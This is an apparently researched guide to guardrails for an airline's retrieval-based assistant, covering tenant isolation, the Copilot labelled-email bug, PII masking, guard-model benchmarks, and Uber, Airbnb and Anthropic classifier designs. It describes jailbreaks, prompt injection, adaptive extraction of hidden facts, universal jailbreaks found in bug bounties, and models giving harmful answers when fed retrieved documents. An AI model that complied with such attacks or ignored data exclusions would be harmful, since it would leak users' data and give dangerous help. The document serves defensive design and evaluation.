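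*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports that controls in the database eliminated leakage between tenants in tests on 50,000 documents. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the leakage had been 0.2% over 1,000 queries, or about two queries, which a short test could miss.

Separate indexes isolate tenants more strongly, but storage and maintenance grow with every tenant. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examined two systems that kept customers' data in a shared index and filtered the results after each search. It found that both could fail to isolate customers who could send complex queries, but did not settle whether the same could happen through an application that allows only a few fixed kinds of query. With only three airlines, separate indexes are practical and safer. The cache needs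 the same separation, or it may serve one airline's answer to another's customer.

### The Copilot confidential-email case

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions from a company's emails and files. A company can label items, for example as "Confidential", and set a data-loss-prevention policy to keep labelled items away from Copilot. In January 2026 customers noticed that Copilot was summarising labelled emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared unaffected.

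The exclusion policy failed, while the permissions on the mailboxes apparently held. Microsoft described the emails as written by the user, in a statement that the news portal GMX relayed from the BBC. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's assurance that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) describes unauthorised access and privacy breaches. Both accounts can be true, because employees were entitled to read their own mail but their companies had forbidden Copilot to process it.

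Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and later said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items would have been an easy folder to test. Its author tested the repaired policy with a labelled email about an invented project, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply still confirms that the email exists, which would matter if someone other than the email's author were asking.

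The airline can test its exclusions by placing a restricted document with a unique, made-up phrase in every folder it indexes. After each release, it searches for those phrases from an ordinary customer account.

### What users can recover through answers

Permissions do not stop users from copying a collection that they are only supposed to consult. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of copying on a RAG system with 192 documents that contained hidden facts. A filter against copied phrases reduced long verbatim copying to 0.0%, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with three questions. The generator was a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the share may differ for larger models.

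Most published defences have not been tested this way. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, and only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached the user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them. The improvements reported in 108 of the papers are therefore weak evidence that the defences work. Strong protection can also make answers much worse. One defence withheld passages based on their similarity to the question, which reduced copying but cut the answers' overlap with reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

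The embeddings also need protection, because attackers can sometimes turn them back into text. In one system in the survey, deleted embeddings stayed recoverable until somebody rebuilt the index, which matters if a passenger has asked the airline to erase their data.

The airline loses little if someone copies its published fare rules. But it should keep staff memos out of any index that customers can search, even if it filters the answers.

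### Masking personal data before an outside call

If the generator runs on another company's servers, every request sends material outside the airline, even if the customer is allowed to see it. *Masking* replaces personal details with placeholders before the text is sent. A detector uses patterns to look for items with a fixed form, such as card numbers, and usually a model to look for names and addresses. For example, "I'm Ana Reis, call me on 555 0142 about my father's ticket" becomes "I'm [NAME_1], call me on [PHONE_1] about my father's ticket".

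The airline keeps a table that links each placeholder to the original detail and uses it to restore the details in the generator's answer. Each passenger must keep the same placeholder throughout a conversation, or the generator may treat one passenger as two. The table is itself personal data, so the airline should protect it and delete it when it is no longer needed.

Masking can remove information that the answer depends on. If it hides the travel date, the generator's input no longer shows whether the customer is asking before departure. The airline's software could replace the date with "departs in three days" instead.

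Detectors also make mistakes, and the survey by Liu and colleagues reports some high error rates. One system that masked personal details in retrieved documents had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on company emails. A filter for confidential business material caught only 74.35% of it when users did not name the project concerned. Another filter blocked attempts to extract data in English but had leakage rates of 7.5% in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. These systems did different jobs from a detector that screens outgoing requests, so the airline can't take its own error rate from them. Even a much better detector would miss many personal details at the airline's scale. If 20,000 of its 100,000 daily requests contained one personal detail each and the detector caught 95% of them, 1,000 details would still go out every day.

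The survey also reports that masking names and similar details reduced retrieval recall by up to 35%. If the airline runs the embedding model and reranker on its own servers, it can search with the original text and mask only what it sends to the generator, which should avoid this loss. If it rents them from a provider, it has to mask the question before the search.

To measure its own detector, the airline can have employees mark the personal details in a sample of conversations in each language it serves. They should count the details the detector missed and the harmless text it masked, such as a flight number it mistook for part of a phone number.

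## Screening requests and answers

Access permissions keep other people's records out of the context, but they don't stop a customer from asking for betting tips or the generator from drafting a reply that insults the customer. To catch these, the airline needs guardrails that check the text itself. It puts one before the generator to screen customers' messages and another after it to screen drafted answers.

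Both guardrails enforce a policy that someone has to write. The rules on harm, such as threats, hate and advice on self-harm, are much the same at every company, but the rules on what the assistant is for differ for every product. Developers train most ready-made guard models to recognise harm, so a polite question about an election will usually pass even if it is outside the assistant's scope.

### Five ways to build the check

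Fixed rules, such as a card-number pattern or a list of banned phrases, take very little computation and always give the same result for the same text. They work well for text with a fixed form, but they don't account for meaning. An airline that blocks the word "bomb" will stop a customer who asks whether a bath bomb can go in hand luggage, and will miss a threat that avoids the word.

A similarity check compares a message's embedding with those of stored examples, some allowed and some forbidden, and gives the message the label of its nearest neighbours. The check is very fast, but two messages can be close in meaning even when only one of them is permitted. For example, "Refund my ticket to my card" and "Refund my neighbour's ticket to my card" will have very similar embeddings.

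A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained further on labelled examples to sort text into allowed and not allowed. It can be small and accurate, but the policy it has learned is stored in its weights, so changing the policy usually requires new examples and more training.

The airline could instead give a general model its policy in plain English and ask whether a message complies. Nobody has to label training examples, and an employee can change the policy in minutes. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, to work this way. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model applied several policies at once and got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The scores are low partly because a single wrong label made the whole answer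 wrong. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

A longer policy doesn't always help. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) had four general models label 1,400 requests as harmful or harmless, using instructions of different lengths. GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with a very short instruction and 89.8% with a longer one that listed the categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer instruction. So the airline has to test its wording on the model it will use.

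The remaining option is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens every message and sends doubtful ones to a stronger check. If the cheap check costs 1 unit per message, the strong one costs 10, and 5% of messages reach the strong one, the average cost per message is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units, instead of 10 for the strong check alone. However, the strong check never screens the messages that the cheap one clears. If the cheap check sends on 98% of the airline's 500 bad requests and the strong one catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 465, compared with 475 for the strong check alone. Builders therefore set the cheap check to flag generously, since a false alarm at that stage adds the cost of a strong check but doesn't block anyone.

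OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model processes. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches, according to TechInformed, so the classifiers must save a substantial amount of computing.

### Guard models in current use

Companies that sell guard models publish many of the comparisons between them. Waibl and colleagues, who sell none, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. These are some of their results on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests:

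| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Seconds per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 92.9% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| Lakera Guard (default) | Guard model | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
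| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard model | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The best guard models match the best general models and respond several times faster. The speed matters more than the cost, because customers may notice the extra second a general model takes. At the prices in this test, checking the airline's 100,000 daily requests would cost about $13 with Qwen3Guard, or 40 cents with batch processing, and about $49 with GPT-5.2.

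The reported rates of false blocks may be too low. With only 300 harmless requests, a result of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean nearly 1,300 customers wrongly blocked each day at the airline. The researchers also left out borderline requests, so the test included nothing like the bath bomb example.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, stands out for having three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. To create the middle label, Qwen (2025) trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, then marked texts as controversial where the models' labels differed. An operator chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The F1 scores reported here combine the share of harmful texts the model caught with the share of its flags that were right. On a test set with strict labels, the 8B model scored 91.4 in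 strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a more permissive set, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The average that Qwen advertises uses the better mode for each test, which an operator can't do with live traffic.

Guard models also differ in how well they work across languages. On one multilingual test, WildGuard, another guard model, scored 93.9 in English but 17.3 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode scored 92.1 and 88.4. An airline that tested both models only in English would miss the large gap in Arabic.

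PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detect attacks rather than harmful subjects, while Lakera Guard detects both. Waibl and colleagues' tests of these models included harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. The researchers count the flagged imitations as errors, but an airline might not mind them, since few customers write ordinary questions that way. Lakera Guard also blocked 20.3% of plain, harmless requests, which is more worrying.

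The specialist models did better than the general models at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attempts with 0.3% false blocks, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general models had been instructed to check for harm rather than injection.

In the same study, a small Mistral model at first caught about 97% of harmful requests, but another Mistral model had written many of them. After the researchers paraphrased those requests with a different model, the small model's score fell to 94%. To avoid inflated scores in its own tests, the airline should use messages from people or from a different family of models than the guard model.

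### Uber's allowlist

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model built by Uber that checks each message and answer against written lists of what a particular agent is for. A language model drafts an allowlist from the agent's code, tools and instructions. Engineers then add legitimate requests that they find in real traffic.

The engineers considered four designs. Similarity search was the fastest, but they rated its accuracy low and would have had to maintain a set of examples for every agent. A fine-tuned classifier worked well on agents from its training data but worse on new ones. A hybrid that used similarity search for clear cases and a language model for the rest was accurate but required two systems. They chose a language model alone, with the lists in its prompt. The published comparison consists of ratings such as "low" and "high", so it doesn't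 show how large the differences were.

Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models on outside providers' servers could not do that consistently, so the engineers compared five that they could run themselves:

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Out-of-scope requests let through | Generic attacks let through | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
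| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The model Uber chose has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it can be faster than the 8-billion-parameter model. It let through more attacks than any of the others, but Uber accepted that because the smaller models blocked far too many legitimate requests and the other large model was too slow.

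To measure the effect of the lists, the engineers built a benchmark called PAGE, with 2,180 labelled messages for four invented agents that handle office documents, Slack messages, banking and travel. It covers both users' messages and agents' answers. Of the total, 1,004 messages are legitimate and most of the rest are attacks or out of scope. The hardest out-of-scope messages are requests that would be perfectly proper for a different agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the bank. The remaining 180 mix a legitimate request with an improper one, and the main results leave those out:

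| What the guard model received | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Misses | False blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
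| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

A general description was enough to catch most attacks. The allowlist helped mainly by catching harmless requests sent to the wrong assistant, without blocking more legitimate ones. The blocklist caught few of these misdirected requests because it mostly described attacks. A longer blocklist would have caught more, but no list can cover everything outside an airline assistant's purpose.

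Adding a blocklist to an allowlist cut the number of bad messages the guard model let through from 47 to 20, but raised the number of legitimate messages it blocked from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist adds nothing useful, but a bank might well accept blocking more legitimate messages in order to stop more bad ones. Uber's own production system keeps a shared blocklist of known attacks alongside each agent's allowlist, so that an attack discovered at one agent can be blocked at all of them.

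Messages that mix allowed and disallowed requests are a problem for any strict allowlist. The guard model blocked 92.2% of them. If a customer writes "Can I get a refund on my bereavement fare, and could you help me with the eulogy?", the airline probably wants to answer only the first half, but a guardrail that can only allow or block the whole message cannot do that.

### How Uber keeps the check fast

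A language model processes its whole prompt, then writes its output one token at a time. Writing is usually the slow part of a chat. Uber's guard model writes only one token, for allow or block, so it spends nearly all its time processing the prompt.

The instructions and policy are the same in every call and make up about 93% of the input tokens. They come first in the prompt, so the server processes them once, stores the result and reuses it. For each new call, it processes only the customer's message or the agent's answer. If the airline put the time or the customer's name at the top of the prompt, the server could not reuse the stored result for the text after it.

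Pal and colleagues give two sets of response times for the same model. The median was 95 milliseconds in the model comparison. In a later test on one accelerator, with 5 to 50 calls a second, the median was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. New serving software explains part of the difference, but it reduced call times by only about 30%, which would bring 95 milliseconds down to about 67. The later test also measured the model call alone, without network or application time, and limited prompts to 4,096 tokens, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Customers also wait for the network, so the airline should not plan on 20 milliseconds.

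Screening would need little hardware, since two checks on each of 100,000 requests a day average 2.3 calls a second. The limit on prompt length needs more thought. In Uber's traffic, 2.1% of prompts exceeded the limit, and the system rejected them before they reached the model. A customer who pastes in a long email chain about a cancelled trip may exceed it, and needs a better reply than an error.

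### How far Uber's results can be trusted

The engineers refined the allowlist by studying its mistakes on PAGE, then reported the improvement on PAGE. That would normally be a serious flaw, because a list can be tuned to one set of questions. To check, they split the messages into parts and tested each version of the list on a part they had not used to develop it. Accuracy still rose, from 92.4% to 96.0% with two parts and from 91.9% to 96.1% to 96.7% with three, so most of the gain appears to be real. However, the parts are not very independent, because many attacks came from the same templates and about 17% of the messages written for the four agents duplicate another message's text.

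The labels in PAGE follow the same allowlists that the guard model enforces, so the benchmark measures how well the model applies a list but can't reveal that the list is incomplete. If the airline forgot to include questions about travelling with a coffin or an urn, a test built from its allowlist would count blocking those questions as correct. Only real customers' messages would expose the gap. In production, Uber reports false blocks below 1% and misses below 2% across various agents, which is better than on PAGE.

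The results on attacks are mixed. The 97.0% on PAGE comes largely from template-written attacks, and the same model let through 15% of generic attacks in the earlier comparison, which used a real Uber agent. In another experiment, language models attacked the guardrail and could try again after a failure. The guardrail blocked more than 85% of the strongest attacker's attempts when that attacker had the complete allowlist, and at least 90% in the other conditions. But the attacking models refused to take part 17% to 71% of the time on the first turn, so a determined person might do better.

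The study does not cover some threats. The guardrail checks only the user's message and the final answer, not the tool actions in between. If the generator pays a refund to the wrong account and then writes a polite confirmation, checking the answer cannot prevent the payment. The guardrail also checks each message separately, so it could miss an attack spread over several messages that each look harmless. The experiments did not include instructions hidden in documents.

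### Airbnb's layers

Airbnb protects its customer-support assistant with several checks in sequence, according to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Ordinary code removes encodings and other disguises from each message before any model reads it. Fine-tuned classifiers then check user messages and the assistant's drafts for jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful content.

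Two of Airbnb's measures address weaknesses in judging each message separately. The system recognises repeat offenders, so a user's tenth suspicious message doesn't get the same treatment as the first. It also deletes blocked messages from the conversation history. Otherwise the generator would receive them again as context for the next reply, and the attack could still work.

Trained classifiers are slow to update, so Airbnb has quicker ways to respond to a new attack. Engineers can add a text pattern to a blocklist, then write a new instruction for a general model, and later train a classifier to replace both. Uber can respond about as quickly because it keeps its policy in editable lists. Airbnb doesn't report error rates, so its account doesn't show which company's design blocks more attacks. The two designs could also be combined, and the airline has good reason to do so, because code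 that cleans up the text adds little overhead and an allowlist covers the off-topic requests that attack classifiers don't catch.

### Training classifiers from a written policy

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* combine the accuracy of trained classifiers with some of the flexibility of a written policy. The company built them to stop people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" lists what is permitted, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is not, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

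Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write many requests and answers for each category of permitted and forbidden content. They varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak styles, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. When the policy changes, a model can write new training examples much faster than people can collect and label real ones. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because they teach the classifiers what not to block.

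In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers had also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Nobody found one against an early version in more than 3,000 hours, but that version refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

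The first generation was vulnerable because one classifier read the question and another read the answer, and attackers could make each text look harmless by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to defeat but took 50% more computation, so they turned it into a cascade. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the generator already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

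| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

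The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier needs, which is the clearest result. Part of that saving came from a newer and better-optimised model rather than from the cascades. In the third system, that model accounts for a threefold saving out of a 5.4-fold total.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they ran a first-generation design, its rate was only 0.073%. The last three systems in the table had too few weaknesses (one, two and five) to rank them by robustness. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts working outside the programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

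If the airline rents its generator, it can't add a probe because it has no access to the model's internal numbers, but it can copy the rest. A model can turn the airline's fare and conduct policies into thousands of labelled examples, and a small classifier trained on them can select which messages to send to a larger classifier.

### Answers that users read as they appear

Many chat products *stream* an answer, showing each word as the generator produces it. If the guardrail needs the complete answer, the user may have read any harmful part before the check starts. The application can then delete the text from the screen, but the user may already have taken a screenshot.

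A guard model can check an answer at every token as it streams. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. The stream stopped when the prediction crossed a threshold. Qwen released a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each new token without processing the earlier ones again. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so one odd word does not end the conversation. It was about two points less accurate than the version that reads complete answers.

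The guard model does not always stop a problematic answer in time. In a test on 813 answers, about 86% of its first flags fell in the sentence where human annotators had located the start of the problem. When the text also included the informal reasoning of the model that wrote the answer, the guard model detected the problem within 128 tokens only about two-thirds of the time.

Many published scores ignore how late a guard model flags an unsafe answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guard models, counts an unsafe answer as caught if the model flags it at any point. A model therefore gets the same credit for flagging the last word, when the user has already read the whole answer, as for flagging the first.

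The surrounding software can also fail. While outsiders were attacking the early version of Anthropic's classifiers, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier flagged an answer. As a result, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak even though the classifier had worked. The airline should test what reaches the customer's screen, not only what the guard model decides.

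A buffer reduces users' exposure to unsafe text by keeping the displayed text a little behind the generator. Qwen tested a 40-token buffer. When the guard model flagged something, the system returned to a point before the problem and had the generator try again, up to five times. The share of responses to harmful prompts that a judging model considered safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. The generator was small and the prompts were all harmful or designed to look harmful, so an ordinary customer would rarely notice a delay.

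OpenAI sometimes lets its slower reasoning model check content in the background while the user continues, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. This is reasonable when brief exposure to harmful content does little damage, but it would be a mistake for a refund, which the airline can't easily take back.

The airline does not need to stream most of its answers, because they are a few sentences long and the source checker has to read the whole draft anyway. The airline can show a progress message, hold the answer until every check has finished, and stream only long texts such as a multi-city itinerary.

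### What to do after a block

A refusal is the simplest response and often the right one for an abusive message. It should include what the assistant can help with and another way to reach the airline, since some people who read it will have done nothing wrong. It shouldn't identify the exact phrase that triggered the block, because that would help an attacker adjust the next attempt. If a message asks for both a refund and a eulogy, the reply can offer to help with only the refund.

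Redaction removes the offending part and lets the rest through. It works well for a stray phone number in an otherwise good answer. Removing a clause or a whole sentence is riskier. If the airline's software removed "unless you have already checked in" from a refund rule, the remaining sentence would read normally but misstate the rule.

A blocked draft is worth retrying, because the generator may produce an acceptable answer the second time, especially if it is told why the first was blocked. Each retry adds delay and cost, so the airline should allow one or two. If a supplier's own classifier stopped the answer, the gateway should use its fallback, because sending the same request to the same model usually fails again, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

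Under the same guidance, developers should remove or rephrase the blocked message before continuing, or else the following requests will be refused too. Airbnb deletes blocked messages for security, but here deletion also lets an innocent customer continue the conversation. The airline should first save any useful facts from the message, such as the booking reference, so that the customer doesn't have to retype them. It also needs to count these refusals separately in its logs, because Anthropic's service returns them as successful responses and a monitor that checks only for errors will miss them.

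Passing the conversation to a person is the best remedy for a false block, but it can overwhelm the staff. If the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, 995 customers a day would join the queue, along with some of the people who sent the 500 bad requests. The airline can sort them by Qwen3Guard's three labels, refusing messages labelled unsafe and offering a human agent to anyone whose message is labelled controversial. A customer who mentions a death in the family should get that offer whatever the label.

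## How retrieved documents change the behaviour of models and guardrails

Retrieved documents can lead a generator to answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse, and can change how a guard model classifies the same message. Experiments published since 2025 have found both effects with ordinary documents that contain no instructions planted by an attacker. The airline therefore has good reason to check whether its combined system is as safe as its parts, even if it chooses a generator that refuses nearly every harmful request, a guard model that did well in tests, and an index of ordinary help pages.

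### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them, and the number of risk categories its unsafe answers fell into rose from 7 to all 16.

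Wikipedia does contain some dangerous material, such as accounts of famous computer viruses. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had two models check the passages and counted a passage as unsafe only if both flagged it. Just 5.3% of the searches returned an unsafe passage. These are the shares of questions that received unsafe answers from six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
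| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe passages did more harm when retrieved, but they were so rare that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe passages. The figures for safe passages may be slightly too high, because a passage counted as safe if only one of the two models flagged it.

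Retrieval changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour very little, so it doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals. Gemma-7B also looks robust, but a model that is bad at using documents will look safe in this kind of test. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, Gemma-7B got only 42.5% right, compared with Claude's 77.8%. It refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages held nothing relevant.

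An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved passages were safe, and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model turned harmless information to a harmful use, as when a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS became advice on escaping pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training is too narrow, because developers mostly train models to refuse questions that come without documents, and a request to answer from sources looks different. A relevant, respectable passage may also make a model more likely to treat the topic as acceptable. They did not test this explanation, but they found that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more documents tended to make it worse.

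All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the airline can't take the rates as estimates for a generator it would rent now.

### Separating the answer from the topic

A retrieved passage about explosives might lead a model to give a harmful response because it contains the answer, because it brings up the subject, or because it makes the context longer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separates these possibilities. A Claude model wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, so the researchers knew which article answered each one. They then put 346 of the questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

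All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, the rate of harmful responses stayed near or fell below the no-document rate for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly from a very low level for Phi, and rose clearly for Qwen. Every model was safest with random documents, which is strong evidence that extra length alone does not cause the increases.

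Some answers given with random documents were safe because the documents lacked the relevant information. For example, Phi was asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it refused because the request was dangerous, and suggested where to find support. With random documents, it replied that the passages were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but the second doesn't show what Phi would do if the documents included a relevant article. With on-topic documents, Qwen sometimes went beyond what the documents contained. In one case it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied harmful steps anyway, apparently from its training.

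The researchers also measured *accuracy*, the share of responses that gave the correct harmful information. Accuracy ranged from 41.0% for Phi to 90.7% for Ministral when the documents contained the answer, and from 6.4% to 26.0% without documents. Rates of harm were lower, since the judges did not flag accurate responses that described historical events or warned that the material was only for education. The researchers thought the judges should have flagged many of the historical descriptions. The rate of harm can also rise with little change in accuracy. On-topic documents raised Qwen's accuracy only from 15.9% to 17.3%, so many of its additional harmful responses probably did not match the expected answer.

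Three guard models judged harm by majority vote, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard but 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. On questions about financial crime, ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of responses and WildGuard flagged 23.0%. The differences between the four conditions were similar whichever judge the researchers used, so the order of the conditions is more trustworthy than any single rate.

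An and colleagues' safe passages most resemble the on-topic condition in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment. An and colleagues saw a rise in most models, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear rise only in Qwen. The use of different models may partly explain this, but the questions also differed. The earlier set included requests to write something harmful, such as a speech promoting climate-change denial, for which an ordinary background article provides enough material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests and asked for specific information. If the passages lack that information, a model can say so. Neither experiment tested whether the difference in questions explains the results.

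### Results on other models

Several other groups have found the same effect, and their results help explain it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether eight open models would carry out a harmful request based on a real web page they had fetched. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

| Page the model received | Average harm score |
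| --- | --- |
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| On-topic page that opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| On-topic page that helps with it | 2.91 |

Even pages full of warnings made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In one case, a model refused a request but wrote a detailed threat when given a fire warden's page on responding to bomb threats. Such responses often included harmful details that were not on the page, and hiding the words specific to the subject restored the refusals. This supports An and colleagues' suggestion that relevant text leads a model to use what it learned in training.

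Commercial models' scores moved in the same direction, but some barely changed. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. None of these is a current leading model, and researchers outside the companies have a practical reason to avoid testing those. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out all commercial models because asking their questions would break the suppliers' terms of service.

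A safety instruction in the prompt may recover some of the safety lost through retrieval. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 57% with web search, and 73% with web search and an instruction to consider ethical and legal concerns. The same instruction did not help a small Mistral model, which refused 57% without it and 55% with it. On 250 harmless prompts, web search did not significantly change the safety of a Llama model's answers, so ordinary customers may never encounter the problem.

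Training can reduce harmful answers much more. In Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues' *SafeSearch* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to search well gave harmful answers to 36.3% of one set of harmful requests. Filtering out unsafe documents reduced the rate only to 35.2%, further evidence that the documents' content is not the main cause. Training the model for safety while it searched reduced the rate to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The rate for a 3-billion-parameter version fell proportionally less, from 63.5% to 15.0%. The airline can't retrain a rented generator, but it can ask the supplier whether safety training included retrieved documents.

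Before this training, the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the requests with no search, 27.3% when it could choose whether to search, and 51.0% when the system always added passages. The airline's guard model should therefore screen each request before the search, so that the system never gathers material for a request it is going to refuse.

Together, these experiments provide good evidence that harmless documents can reduce safety when they are relevant to a harmful request, though the size of the effect depends on the generator. The airline's fare rules seldom concern dangerous subjects, but its pages on prohibited items and security screening do. A question about getting a weapon on board would retrieve those pages.

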